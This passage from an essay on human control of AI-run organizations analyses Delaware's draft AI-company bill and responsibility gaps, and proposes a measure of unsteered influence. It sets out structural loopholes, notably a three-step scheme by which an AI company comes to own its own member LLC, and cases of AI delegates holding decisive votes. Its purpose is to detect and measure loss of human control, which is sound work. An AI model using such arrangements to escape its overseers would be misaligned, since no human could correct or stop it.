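The presumptions apply to the agent and the AIC, but not to the member, the human or company that owns the AIC. The buyer of the printing press could therefore find it easier to win against the AIC than against its owner.

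### Could a memberless LLC own an AI company?

Under the draft, an AIC dissolves "when the AIC has no member." There is no 90-day grace period, and the operating agreement can't change the rule. Bayern reads the uniform act the opposite way. A member's death, or a member company's dissolution or bankruptcy, ends membership automatically. If the sole owner in the earlier example had turned on full autonomy in an AIC and then died, the AIC would have dissolved that day, though its agent might have kept trading until somebody noticed.

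The draft also prohibits an AIC from being another AIC's member, so two AICs can't own each other. But the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the draft doesn't require that LLC to have a human owner. During the trial, an individual couldn't be a member, because only entities could apply and each successful applicant would become the member of its own AIC. Any human owner would therefore be at least one entity removed from the AIC.

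A founder might therefore try to put a memberless LLC in the member's place. Its operating agreement would adopt a program's output, so one program would supervise another. But under Delaware's LLC statute, as under New York's, a company with no members dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days or whatever period the agreement sets. A founder could set a very long period, relying on Bayern's reading of such provisions, but that reading is doubtful. If a court rejected it and held that the LLC had dissolved, the LLC would have stopped being the AIC's member on the date it dissolved, and the AIC would have dissolved with it. Any contract made after that date might then be open to dispute.

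A pair of ordinary LLCs that own each other avoids this problem, and either could be the member of an AIC. There is an even simpler arrangement, because the draft stops an AIC from owning an AIC but not from owning an ordinary LLC:

1. A human owns an LLC, which is the sole member of an AIC.
2. The human transfers the whole of the LLC to the AIC and leaves.
3. The AIC is now the LLC's only member, and the LLC is the AIC's only member.

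The draft's membership rules don't clearly forbid an AIC from having as its member an LLC that it owns, provided that the AIC's stated purpose is wide enough to let it own the LLC. An AIC's certificate of formation must name its member, which an ordinary Delaware LLC's doesn't have to do. In this case, though, the public record would be accurate but unhelpful, because the named member would be a company that the AIC itself owned.

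The arrangement probably wouldn't survive the trial. Applicants must supply names, along with details of key personnel, one human has to serve as the contact, and the committee can refuse anyone. If the human left later, the secretary of state could order the AIC dissolved as contrary to public policy.

A permanent law might not have these safeguards. Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as hoping to move the AIC out of the sandbox if the trial goes well. If the committee were dropped then, the main remaining requirement for human involvement would be the "member representative", an individual the member designates to act for it. The AIC's registered agent must have this person's contact details. But a program that ran the LLC could presumably hire a lawyer as its representative and decide what the lawyer was allowed to do. The attorney general or a creditor could still ask a court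 to dissolve the AIC for cause, but they would first need a reason to investigate it.

Lawmakers could deal with most of this in one sentence requiring every AIC's chain of ownership to end with a human who has the power to change or stop its agent.

### The case for the bill and the case against

Supporters argue that AI agents will do business whatever Delaware decides. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, write that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct visible and give its victims somebody to sue. They expect such businesses to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States doesn't offer them a home. John Nay has an interest in the outcome because he runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the project.

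Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, similarly told its June meeting that Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents use stock trading platforms, and that nobody is clearly accountable when such transactions go wrong. This somewhat overstates the gap in accountability, because under existing agency law a bank whose AI agent placed a disastrous order would have trouble blaming the agent.

LoPucki also thinks that businesses move easily to wherever the rules are weakest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez conclude from this that a state should offer them a supervised way to register, while LoPucki concludes that the system for registering companies is itself dangerous. Supervised registration works for firms that want to be respectable, which may gain from a recognized legal form and clear rules. But it wouldn't reach people who want to hide, because they wouldn't apply to a committee that includes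 the attorney general.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield seemed excessively generous and that its supporters hadn't justified it well enough, according to TechSpot. Zeberkiewicz defends the shield by saying that any LLC protects its owners in this way and that the protection is the incentive to join the trial. But it wouldn't be much of an incentive if an ordinary LLC already gave the same protection. The draft adds protection from claims based on the owner's control of the company, and those claims would be especially useful against someone who had set an agent loose and collected the profits. Baker's criticism seems fair, at least unless courts decide that members must refill an AIC's capital after a disaster.

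Secrecy is also in dispute. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say the aim is to test AI commerce "in daylight", but Quinn points out that many of the records participants would give to regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The committee's decisions couldn't be appealed in court. It would have to publish a final report, but could wait up to six months after the last test ended. The exemption may protect trade secrets, and participants would have to tell each counterparty that it was dealing with a temporary test. But while the trial was running, outsiders would have little information for judging whether it was safe.

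The bill has also drawn attention in Washington, where James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on October 26, 2026, to ask for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. The headline of the committee's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to a "potential for harm" and a "lack of transparency". According to TechSpot, Comer worries that the plan could protect owners and investors when an AI-run company does harm, and he warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states may do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

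The bill was still a draft on November 19, when Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, doesn't expect legislators to consider it before 2027. Because it would tax each AIC $1,000 a year, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. If it passed, the trial would begin within six months, and the act would expire three years after becoming law unless legislators extended it.

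## Can the power of such an organization be traced to any human?

Under Delaware's draft, every AI company would have a named member while it operated. The draft's supporters want victims to have somebody to sue, or what a commentary in Fortune (2026) calls "a defined target." But someone can be sued without having influenced the organization, as a small token holder in a DAO might be, and someone with a lot of influence may be impossible to sue. Whether a person can be credited with an organization's power therefore depends on which kind of connection to it matters.

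### Causing, steering, benefiting and answering

Suppose Bayern's storage company has been running for ten years. The founder, who created it by writing its operating agreement and first software, has died. A contractor directs it using the administrator password, the customers benefit from its cheap storage, and an insurer answers for some of its mistakes, having promised to pay if the company loses customers' files. The owner of a corner shop usually creates, directs, benefits from and answers for the business, which is probably why people seldom distinguish these roles.

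*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) makes part of this distinction for people who work with automated systems, separating an operator's assigned duties from the influence the operator's actions actually have.

We can test whether a person steers the organization by asking whether it would act differently if that person now wanted it to. If the contractor decided tomorrow that the company should keep four copies of each file instead of three, it would keep four. The founder fails this test, and the insurer probably does too, unless the software acts on letters about better backups.

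For this test, "differently" has to mean in the way the person wants, while the organization keeps running. Otherwise, anyone who could shut it down would pass. The person must also already have the means to make the change, or a skilled enough hacker would count as steering many companies. Sometimes only a group can pass, such as 990 of the 1,000 members of Bayern's LLC. Their joint power is real, but 990 scattered strangers are very unlikely ever to use it.

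The test also credits power to people who never use it, such as the passive Swiss director. This seems right for a measure of power, but it would overstate how much such people decide.

### How much did the founder decide?

The best case for crediting the founder is that nobody else chose anything. If the founder sets the storage program to buy from the cheapest provider whenever free space falls below 10%, every order it places for the next forty years carries out the founder's choice.

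In a related argument, *The Start Button Problem* (2025) holds that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person is open to moral blame, because choosing whether to activate it was enough control. That is plausible as a claim about blame. But if the commander sees the mistake after activating the weapon and nobody can recall it, the commander's wishes no longer make any difference. The founder of a memberless LLC is in the same position after leaving, and so were the developers of Tornado Cash once they had given up the operator's role. The developers used a great deal of power in that single act, which left them with none over the pools.

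Founders also differ in how much they decide before they go. One might write a few pages of purchasing and pricing rules, while another might give an AI agent $50,000 and tell it to make money. If the second company is selling garden furniture ten years later, its founder's choice explains why the company exists but hardly explains why it sells furniture. A founder who gives the software more discretion should get less credit for the particular things it does, even though neither founder can control the software any longer.

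Some founders who stop supervising a company can still change what it does. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who has AI agents research a market, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors, with no human oversight after the first instructions. Kolt notes that it would be hard to hold this founder liable for what the agents do. But the founder passes the steering test if a new instruction would redirect the agents.

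An agent can continue to operate after its owner dies, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out. The owner's estate may be able to pay claims for a while, but the owner can no longer explain anything or change their mind.

### Control by the dead

The law has long limited owners' power to control their property after death. The traditional rule against perpetuities limits how long they can leave open who will get it. A gift is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive when it was made. If a woman leaves her farm to "the first of my descendants to walk on Mars", the gift might take effect in 300 years, so the rule makes it void from the start. Many American states have relaxed or abolished the rule.

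The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for the states, sets a related limit on trusts for a noncharitable purpose, which are normally enforceable for at most 21 years. A founder who wanted trustees to keep a program running for its own sake could bind them for only that long, whereas a memberless LLC might keep it running indefinitely. The usual justification for letting companies last forever is that living owners can change them, but a company of Bayern's design could last forever without any owners.

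Charitable trusts can also last forever, but courts can alter their purposes under a doctrine called cy-près, from the French for "as near as possible." Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 for books, lectures and other means of turning public opinion against slavery. After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, the Massachusetts high court redirected the money in 1867 to the education of formerly enslaved people.

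Courts don't do this merely because someone has found a better use for the money. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth roughly $10 million in 1975 to benefit Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. Their value later rose to several hundred million dollars, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. A judge refused in 1986 because it was still possible to spend the money in Marin.

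Buck's will shows that one past choice can have large effects for years, even against the wishes of the people handling the money. If influence means having such effects, the dead can have a lot of it. But Buck couldn't respond when the shares soared, and judges decided how Jackson's money would be used after slavery ended. Cy-près gives living people some control over a charity whose founder is dead, while Bayern's company has no obvious equivalent.

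Counting a dead founder's influence as present human control would be misleading. Imagine a society in which software carried out the instructions of people who had all died, and no living person could change any of it. If a measure credited the dead, that society would count as entirely under human control. It is better to record the founder as a cause of what the organization does and list no one as steering it now.

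### Is an unpredictable model beyond its developer's control?

If a company is run by an AI model rented over the internet, the model's developer has a good claim to credit for the company's power. An update that made the model more cautious about debt could lead thousands of companies, including some whose founders were dead, to order less stock the next morning. But the developer may not know that any particular company exists, so updates give it only crude control over that company. If the company runs its own downloaded copy of the model, the developer can't change that copy at all.

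The usual objection to holding developers responsible is that they can't predict what their systems will do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by supplying instructions. The user is responsible if normal use of a candle burns down the house, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

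A machine that learns while in use can leave no human responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The elevator has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so its maker couldn't have predicted the delay. If nobody had enough control over the elevator to be justly held responsible, there is a responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents, whose behavior users can't predict either, even though they wrote the prompt.

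This claim is about blame. The building's manager may not deserve blame for the half-hour delay, which leaves a gap in responsibility, but still has power over the elevator and can presumably have a technician reset it that afternoon. Unpredictability reduces steering power only when the person changing the settings can't tell what the change will do.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an AI system's objectives emerge from its training, prompts and accumulated memories, a mixture "that no human fully controls or observes." But they want the law to connect each system's actions to the humans most able to control them. Partial control can still be worth crediting, and a user who can rewrite the prompt often has more control than the company that trained the model.

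### Orphan AI

Fagan offers a case in which everyone knows who made the software but its ownership is in doubt. A company called Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI to search patent records for inventions that could link existing ones. Parent tells it to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI creates another program, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc., and sells medical diagnostic software based on discoveries that Parent never filed. (Fagan assumes for the sake of argument that the law lets a program do this.)

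The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns programs that other programs create without instructions. Fagan would instead give Orphan, Inc. to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. Fagan's reason is that Parent would invest less in such tools if it couldn't keep what they produced. Fagan also says courts could make Parent strictly liable for Orphan AI's acts, even those Parent couldn't have foreseen.

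So Parent caused Orphan, Inc. to exist, and under these rules would own it and be responsible for it. But Parent doesn't control it yet, because Parent's directors don't know it exists. If they decided that all diagnostic software should carry a warning, nothing would change at Orphan, Inc. Fagan expects them to take control once they find out, provided they have access to the code.

When an AI system is untraceable, Fagan would often give ownership to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes custody, as with a wild animal. That person would control the system before owning it. In *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024), Fagan had already described an "orphaned" AI that still earns money after its owner has died without a will or disappeared overseas.

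Fagan also observes that the chain of creation always leads back to humans, even if a program written in 2025 creates another a century later. This is a reason not to assign credit by causation alone, because doing so would always credit a human, often one who was dead or did not know what was happening.

### Paying, profiting and being able to stop it

Whoever pays for the computing can stop the software by cutting off the money it needs to run, but that is only a power to stop it, and a profitable storage company pays its own bills from customers' payments. The owner of the machines is in a similar position. Fagan notes that the owner of a private server can switch it off or remove its drives, whereas a program on Amazon's cloud isn't really under Amazon's control. The threat of losing its server might lead an AI agent to drop a product, but it can't change what an immutable contract does.

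Beneficiaries gain power from an organization that reliably serves their interests, even if they don't give it orders, but they don't control everything the organization controls. A man who receives $80,000 a year from a trust can do more than before, but he controls only that money. The trust may own half a shopping center, and he can't choose its tenants. A cat can be the beneficiary of a pet trust, but it has no power over the trust's investments.

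Customers are a partial exception because together they have some power over what a company sells. If most of them abandoned the $5 plan, a pricing program that responds to demand would change it. Customers lose that influence if the company stops needing them, the loss that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

Even if the company can operate only because officials allow it to, that seems too weak a reason to credit them with its power. A state registrar might have the power to strike thousands of companies from the register, and crediting the registrar with everything those companies do would make the registrar one of the most powerful people in the economy.

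Some officials can do more than stop an organization. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, a court asked to dissolve an AI company may order a different remedy. A judge who ordered the company to drop a dangerous product but continue its other business would briefly be directing it. The legislature could also change the rules for all existing AI companies at any time.

### Can everyone escape responsibility?

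Groups of humans can raise the same puzzle without any software. Suppose five directors all vote to dump waste in a river, when three votes would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that changing their own vote would have made no difference. Whether that should excuse them is a question about blame. "Responsibility Voids" (2011), by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, examines committee decisions for which no individual member is morally responsible. The directors' power is easier to locate, because any three of them could have stopped the dumping together.

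*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) considers a way to close such gaps. Someone who couldn't have prevented a harm might still have been able to prevent a situation in which nobody was responsible for it, and one can repeat this reasoning at higher levels. The paper proves that, in its model, going up as many levels as there are decision-makers always closes the gap. A founder who deliberately set up a company that nobody would answer for would be an obvious person to hold responsible at the second level, but still couldn't change what the company did next.

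Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right, because its judgments can differ from those of its members. For example, three directors agree to close a warehouse only if it is both unsafe and too expensive to repair:

| Director | Is it unsafe? | Is it too expensive to repair? | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
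| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each of the two reasons and follows the results, it closes a warehouse that two of its three directors would keep open. That is a good reason to hold the board itself responsible. But each director could have kept the warehouse open by changing one answer (Ben's on safety, for instance), so all three had power over the result. Treating a memberless LLC as an agent might similarly give people something to blame, but it wouldn't mean that any human could control it.

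Other philosophers think there are, if anything, too many responsible people. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver still owes the parents an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. If the lorry drove itself, its engineers, testers, interface designers and users might all owe the parents an answer. This is a persuasive account of what people owe each other after an accident, but it allows that someone can owe an answer without having been able to prevent the accident.

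*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the two ends of this debate as "fatalists", who think the responsibility gap can't be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. The deflationists may well be right about responsibility, since an insurer can pay for lost wedding photographs even if nobody was at fault. But insurance can't let anyone change how the company stores the next customer's photographs.

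### Three organizations

The table shows the credit each candidate would get. The memberless LLC is a storage company that runs a downloaded model, and its founder kept no password. The immutable contract is a Tornado Cash pool. The AI company follows Delaware's draft and has a single human owner, who acts through an ordinary LLC.

| Candidate | Memberless LLC | Immutable contract | Delaware AI company |
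|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Causing it, and perhaps answering for a dangerous design | Causing it, and answering for any unlawful business around it | Causing and steering it, benefiting from it, and answering for it in some cases |
| Model developer | Part of the cause | Nothing, since it uses no model | Part of the cause, with some steering if the developer hosts the model |
| Whoever pays for computing | Customers: keeping it going | Users: paying for their own transactions | Customers, and the owner when it needs more capital |
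| Beneficiaries | Customers: benefiting, with slight joint influence through demand | Users and some token holders: benefiting | The owner and customers: benefiting |
| Officials and operators | Stopping it | Mostly partial stopping; steering only by changing Ethereum itself | Stopping it, with limited steering through courts and legislation |

The owner of the Delaware company passes the test easily. The owner's LLC could change the agent, could rewrite the company's stated purpose at any time, and would be the only party allowed to sue in the company's name. Any profits the agent decided to pay out would go to the owner's LLC. An owner who transferred that LLC to the AI company and had no further involvement would no longer pass.

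## How should a measure of human influence count such an organization?

Set an organization's total influence at 1, and give each person i a share, s_i, equal to the part that this person steers. Whatever remains is the unassigned share, r:

r = 1 − Σs_i

The Σ means adding up everyone's shares. The owner of a corner shop has a share of 1, so r is 0. Nobody steers the memberless storage company whose founder kept no password, so everyone's share is 0 and r is 1. A high r doesn't mean that an AI system has the missing power, since a Tornado Cash pool also has an r of about 1 and uses no AI.

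### Three rules and a hundred organizations

Suppose a society has 100 organizations with equal influence. People steer 90 of them, and nobody steers the other ten. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the later voting examples.

The simplest rule counts every organization as human influence, because people founded it and human law recognizes it. This rule would rate the society 100% human even if nobody steered any of its hundred organizations. Researchers who measure corporate control face a similar choice about whose power to count. In *Measurement of control power in corporate networks*, Stach and Mercik (2021) explain that some methods measure only the power of investors, while a few also measure that of the companies they invest in. They describe investors as "firms without shareholdings." If that means firms in which nobody holds shares, a memberless LLC that bought stock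 would count as an investor.

Another rule divides all of an organization's influence among the nearest humans. For the storage company, these might be the founder's heirs, the registered agent and the lawyer on retainer. Since somebody is always nearest, the measure again puts human influence in the society at 100%, but it does so by crediting people who don't steer the organization.

*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of corporate control with the same flaw. Mercik and Lobos proposed the index in 2016, and one of its steps divides a company's power equally among its members. If three members had 51, 25 and 24 votes, the first could decide everything alone, yet each would get a third of the power. In 2018 Mercik and Stach changed this step to divide the power in proportion to how decisive each member is, so a member who is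 never decisive gets none. If no human is ever decisive, no human receives any power under this rule, which is a reason to leave the power unassigned.

The last rule credits people only with what they steer and reports r openly.

| Rule | Human influence | Unassigned share |
|---|---|---|
| Count every organization as human | 100% | 0% |
| Divide everything among the nearest humans | 100% | 0% |
| Report r openly | 90% | 10% |

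Reporting r openly is the best of these options, and European law has a close precedent. *Article 63 Obligations of legal entities* (2024), part of a European Union regulation against money laundering, requires a company that can't find its beneficial owner to file a statement that it has none or that it couldn't determine who the owner is. The company must justify the statement and list its senior managers separately. The list gives officials someone to contact, but the regulation's preamble specifies that these managers "are not the beneficial owners."

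A measure should keep the same distinction between an organization that nobody steers and one that nobody is known to steer. If investigators were sure that nobody steered six of the ten organizations but couldn't tell about the other four, they should report human influence as between 90% and 94%.

Real organizations also differ in size. If influence were measured by spending, and the ten did only 2% of the society's spending, the unassigned share would be 2%. When companies own each other, the same spending can be counted more than once. *The network of global corporate control* (2011) shows that a standard way of adding up indirect control severely overestimates the power of firms in ownership loops. For example, two LLCs, A and B, might be each other's only members and spend $1 million each. If A gets credit for B's million and then for everything B controls, which includes A's own million,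 the calculation repeats and the total grows without limit. It is simpler to treat the pair as one organization that spends $2 million, all of it unassigned if nobody steers either company.

The unassigned share, r, doesn't show how concentrated human power is. It would be 0 if one person steered all 100 organizations, and also if 100 people steered one each. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares, would be 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Kulveit and colleagues worry both that AI will concentrate power in a few people and that power will pass to AI systems, so a measure for their purposes would need both figures.

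Some researchers measure each person's power separately instead of dividing a total into shares. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. By this definition, a storage company that nobody steers could still increase its customers' power by storing their files safely and cheaply. That kind of power is also worth measuring, but the paper sets aside people's power to influence one another, which the shares are meant to capture.

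### When an AI system has some of the votes

Humans and an AI system may also share control of an organization. Suppose an AI delegate holds 40 of a DAO's 100 votes, three people hold 25, 20 and 15, and a proposal needs more than 50 to pass. Assume for now that nobody can take the AI's votes away.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a voter's support is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every group that could pass a proposal and counts the voters in each group without whom it would lose.

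| Voters in favor | Total votes | Decisive voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI and 25 | 65 | Both |
| AI and 20 | 60 | Both |
| AI and 15 | 55 | Both |
| AI, 25 and 20 | 85 | AI |
| AI, 25 and 15 | 80 | AI |
| AI, 20 and 15 | 75 | AI |
| 25, 20 and 15 | 60 | All three people |
| All four | 100 | None |

The AI has six of the 12 decisive positions, so it has half the power with 40% of the votes. Each person has two, or a sixth of the power, and the one with 25 votes is no more powerful than the one with 15. The unassigned share is therefore one half.

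With 51 votes, the AI would have all the power. The people would hold 49% of the votes between them but would never be decisive, so r would be 1.

These figures are the normalized index, in which the shares add up to 1. Abeltino and colleagues also describe a raw version, which divides each voter's count by the number of groups the other voters could form, here eight. Each raw score is the chance that the voter would be decisive if everyone else voted at random. In the example with 40 votes, the AI scores 75% and each person 25%. The four scores add up to 150%, so they can't serve as shares of one organization.

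The example also shows a weakness in Xia and colleagues' proposal to restrict AI agents to a fixed fraction of a DAO's voting power, a limit that no DAO currently enforces. A limit of 40% would still let this AI have half the power. L2BEAT's proposal to leave Event Horizon with 100,000 votes was better designed in this respect. L2BEAT argued that a delegate of that size couldn't decisively swing any vote.

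The index has serious limits, though. It treats every combination of voters as equally likely, but if the three people always voted together, their 60 votes would decide everything and r would be 0. The result also depends on which index is used. The Johnston index gives one unit to each winning group that has at least one decisive voter, split equally among its decisive voters. Seven groups qualify, and the AI gets 4.5 of the seven units, or 64% of the power. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) notes that power indices never became widely accepted for measuring shareholder voting, partly because of such inconsistencies.

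The index also combines the power to steer decisions and the power to block them in one number. If proposals needed 61 votes, the AI would still have exactly half of the decisive positions, five of ten. But it would now have a veto, because the people's 60 votes could no longer pass anything without it. Saying that the AI has half the power would describe both situations poorly.

The result also depends on who supplied the AI's 40 votes. The ordinary index gives power only to those who cast votes, and *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2020) extends it to people who lend theirs. If a woman lent the AI all 40 votes and can reclaim them before any vote that matters to her, the steering test credits her with the AI's half and r is 0. If she has died or lost her key, r is one half again.

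### An owner in name only

A founder who wanted the storage company to look human-run could pay a cousin $200 to stay on as its only member. The cousin would sign the operating agreement once and probably forget about it. The agreement would adopt the program's output and require any amendment to have the consent of another company run by the same program.

A measure based on membership would give the company's only human member a share of 1. The unassigned share would fall from 1 to 0 for $200, although the company would make the same decisions as before.

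The cousin lacks steering power because she can't change anything, not because she is passive. People can have steering power without using it. For example, the one member of an AI company under Delaware's draft could be just as passive and still be able to change the agent. A list of members wouldn't show this difference.

Britain's register takes a better approach. Companies must report any "person with significant control", such as someone who has more than 25% of the shares or votes. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, counted about 5.2 million individual owners for 6.1 million entities, and 96% of the recorded relationships between owners and entities involved an individual. Taken at face value, these records show an economy controlled almost entirely by humans, which is probably close to the truth today. But the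 records would look the same if many of those people were like the cousin.

False names are already a problem. Tax Policy Associates gives the example of an oligarch whose personal chef owns a Panamanian company that owns a British one. The British company should report the oligarch, but some companies report an employee and others report nobody. The UK government expects a company to send a formal notice to any shareholder it suspects of acting for someone else, but in the storage company's case the program would have to send it.

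An entry of "none" is hard to interpret too. A British company with no controlling person must say so in its register, which can't be left empty. But the company may have ten human shareholders with 10% each who can steer it together, in which case its r is 0.

Titles can also make an organization look less human-controlled than it is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions Diella, an AI chatbot that Albania appointed as a government minister, as a system that has taken over decisions "at least on paper." If officials can overrule or reprogram Diella, a measure that credited it with a ministry's power would understate human influence, the opposite error from crediting the cousin.

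### What to look at instead

The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) suggests better evidence. It counts someone who can change the business plan or appoint and remove the chief executive without anyone else's agreement, even if they never use that right. Influence without a formal right also counts, as when a founder has sold most of their shares but the majority shareholders almost always follow their recommendations. Regulators, lenders, suppliers and customers normally don't count. The guidance is therefore close to the steering test but broader, because someone who can single-handedly veto changes to the business plan can also count, even if they can't direct the company. The main exception is for vetoes that protect minority investors, such as a veto over winding up the company. A measure of steering power that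 used the guidance would have to record vetoes separately.

In an organization that uses AI, an investigator could look for four things.

| Indicator | What to find out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade keys | Who can change the software, and how many people must sign | The keyholder may be another company or program |
| Power to replace the manager | Who can dismiss the AI agent or switch its model | The right may be impossible to use in practice |
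| Overrides used | How often people reject or reverse the software's decisions | A reliable system needs few overrides |
| Votes cast by AI | How many votes AI systems cast, and how often those votes are decisive | A human may be able to take the votes back |

Upgrade keys and the power to replace the manager probably deserve the most weight, because they show what people could do if they wanted to. For a DAO, some of this evidence is public. Arbitrum's token holders, for example, backed a proposal, posted by chvax.eth as *AIP: DVP Quorum*, to upgrade the contracts that count their votes and change how the quorum is calculated. This is good evidence that people can still rewrite the rules.

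How often people override the software is one sign of whether they use their power over it. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring the fraction of actions that AI tools initiate and the rate at which humans override them. It predicts that organizations with weak boundaries around AI will see more machine-made decisions and less real human intervention, as approval becomes a formality. But an override rate of 1% could mean either that the software is right 99% of the time or that the reviewer has stopped reading. One way to find out would be to add a few obviously bad decisions to the queue, such as an order for 400 terabytes instead of 40, and count how many the reviewer catches.

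*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) distinguishes a delegate's potential voting power from how often the delegate's vote changed a result. At Compound, four of the largest delegates together held most of the potential power but seldom changed a result. The paper also found that large delegates often vote the same way as small ones. The large delegates could still have mattered if they had disagreed, so a measure of influence should report both figures.

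Agreement with the result is even weaker evidence, since the agents in *DAO-AI* agreed with past results without influencing any of them.

Turnout can rise without any increase in human influence, as it did when Event Horizon replaced people with agents. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* recommends that funders of such projects specify human participation as the target. Measures of decentralization can also rise without any increase in human influence. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) treats all inactive token holders as a single large voter, the "inactivity whale", and proves that a DAO usually becomes more decentralized when these holders lend their votes to delegates, as long as no delegate is too big. Lending the votes to a dozen independent AI systems could increase measured decentralization in the same way.

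A high share of AI votes can also mislead, by making human influence look smaller than it is. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a three-step design for a DAO. In the last step, AI agents stand in for each group affected by a proposal, and the DAO accepts their combined evaluation as final, without human approval. AI would cast all the votes, but anyone who could rewrite the agents' instructions or the criteria they apply would still steer the DAO. The unassigned share would be 1 only if nobody could change those instructions or criteria.

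### Are such cases too rare to matter?

Such organizations are certainly rare. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. Of the 750 projects with a usable description, only ten were described as having agents that participate in governance, and a description doesn't prove that the agents do anything. None of the known AI-run businesses is clearly free of human steering. A realistic estimate of r for today's economy might be smaller than the error in measuring everything else.

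That justifies putting little effort into estimating r for now, but not leaving it out. While r is close to 0, all three rules give nearly the same answer, and adding a column takes almost no work. The rules diverge only if unsteered organizations become common, and a measure that had always counted those organizations as human would then show no change.

Partial cases may also matter much sooner. Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, had replaced its outside advisers on shareholder votes with an internal AI-driven platform called Proxy IQ. According to Private Banker International, the platform will analyze data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produce recommendations for human portfolio managers. If those managers can reject the advice, r is still 0. But if they accepted it at 2,990 of 3,000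 meetings, the override rate would be about 0.3%, which would be a reason to check how closely they read it. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that AI systems can function as decision-makers while humans formally keep the final say.

### Doesn't passive ownership raise the same problem?

Millions of people own shares through pension funds and have never voted at a company meeting. If the cousin shouldn't get credit for the storage company's power, it seems that these shareholders shouldn't get credit for the power of the companies they own.

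A measure of human influence mostly shouldn't credit passive shareholders with a company's power, at least as individuals. But when the owners of an ordinary company are passive, other people steer it. Its executives choose the products and set the budget, and a fairly small shareholder can have a lot of control if everyone else's holdings are tiny. Suppose such a company spends $10 million a year, and a measure wrongly credits all of it to the passive shareholders instead of the executives. The human total is still correct at $10 million, even though the wrong people are credited. If the measure credits a person with the same spending by a company that no human steers, the human total is $10 million too high.

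The objection is stronger where executives also become passive. A chief executive who approves whatever an AI system recommends may keep the power to reject its recommendations for years, then gradually lose the staff and knowledge needed to run the company without it. No document would record when that power disappeared. The company's unassigned share could be rising even though it still had shareholders, directors and a human chief executive.
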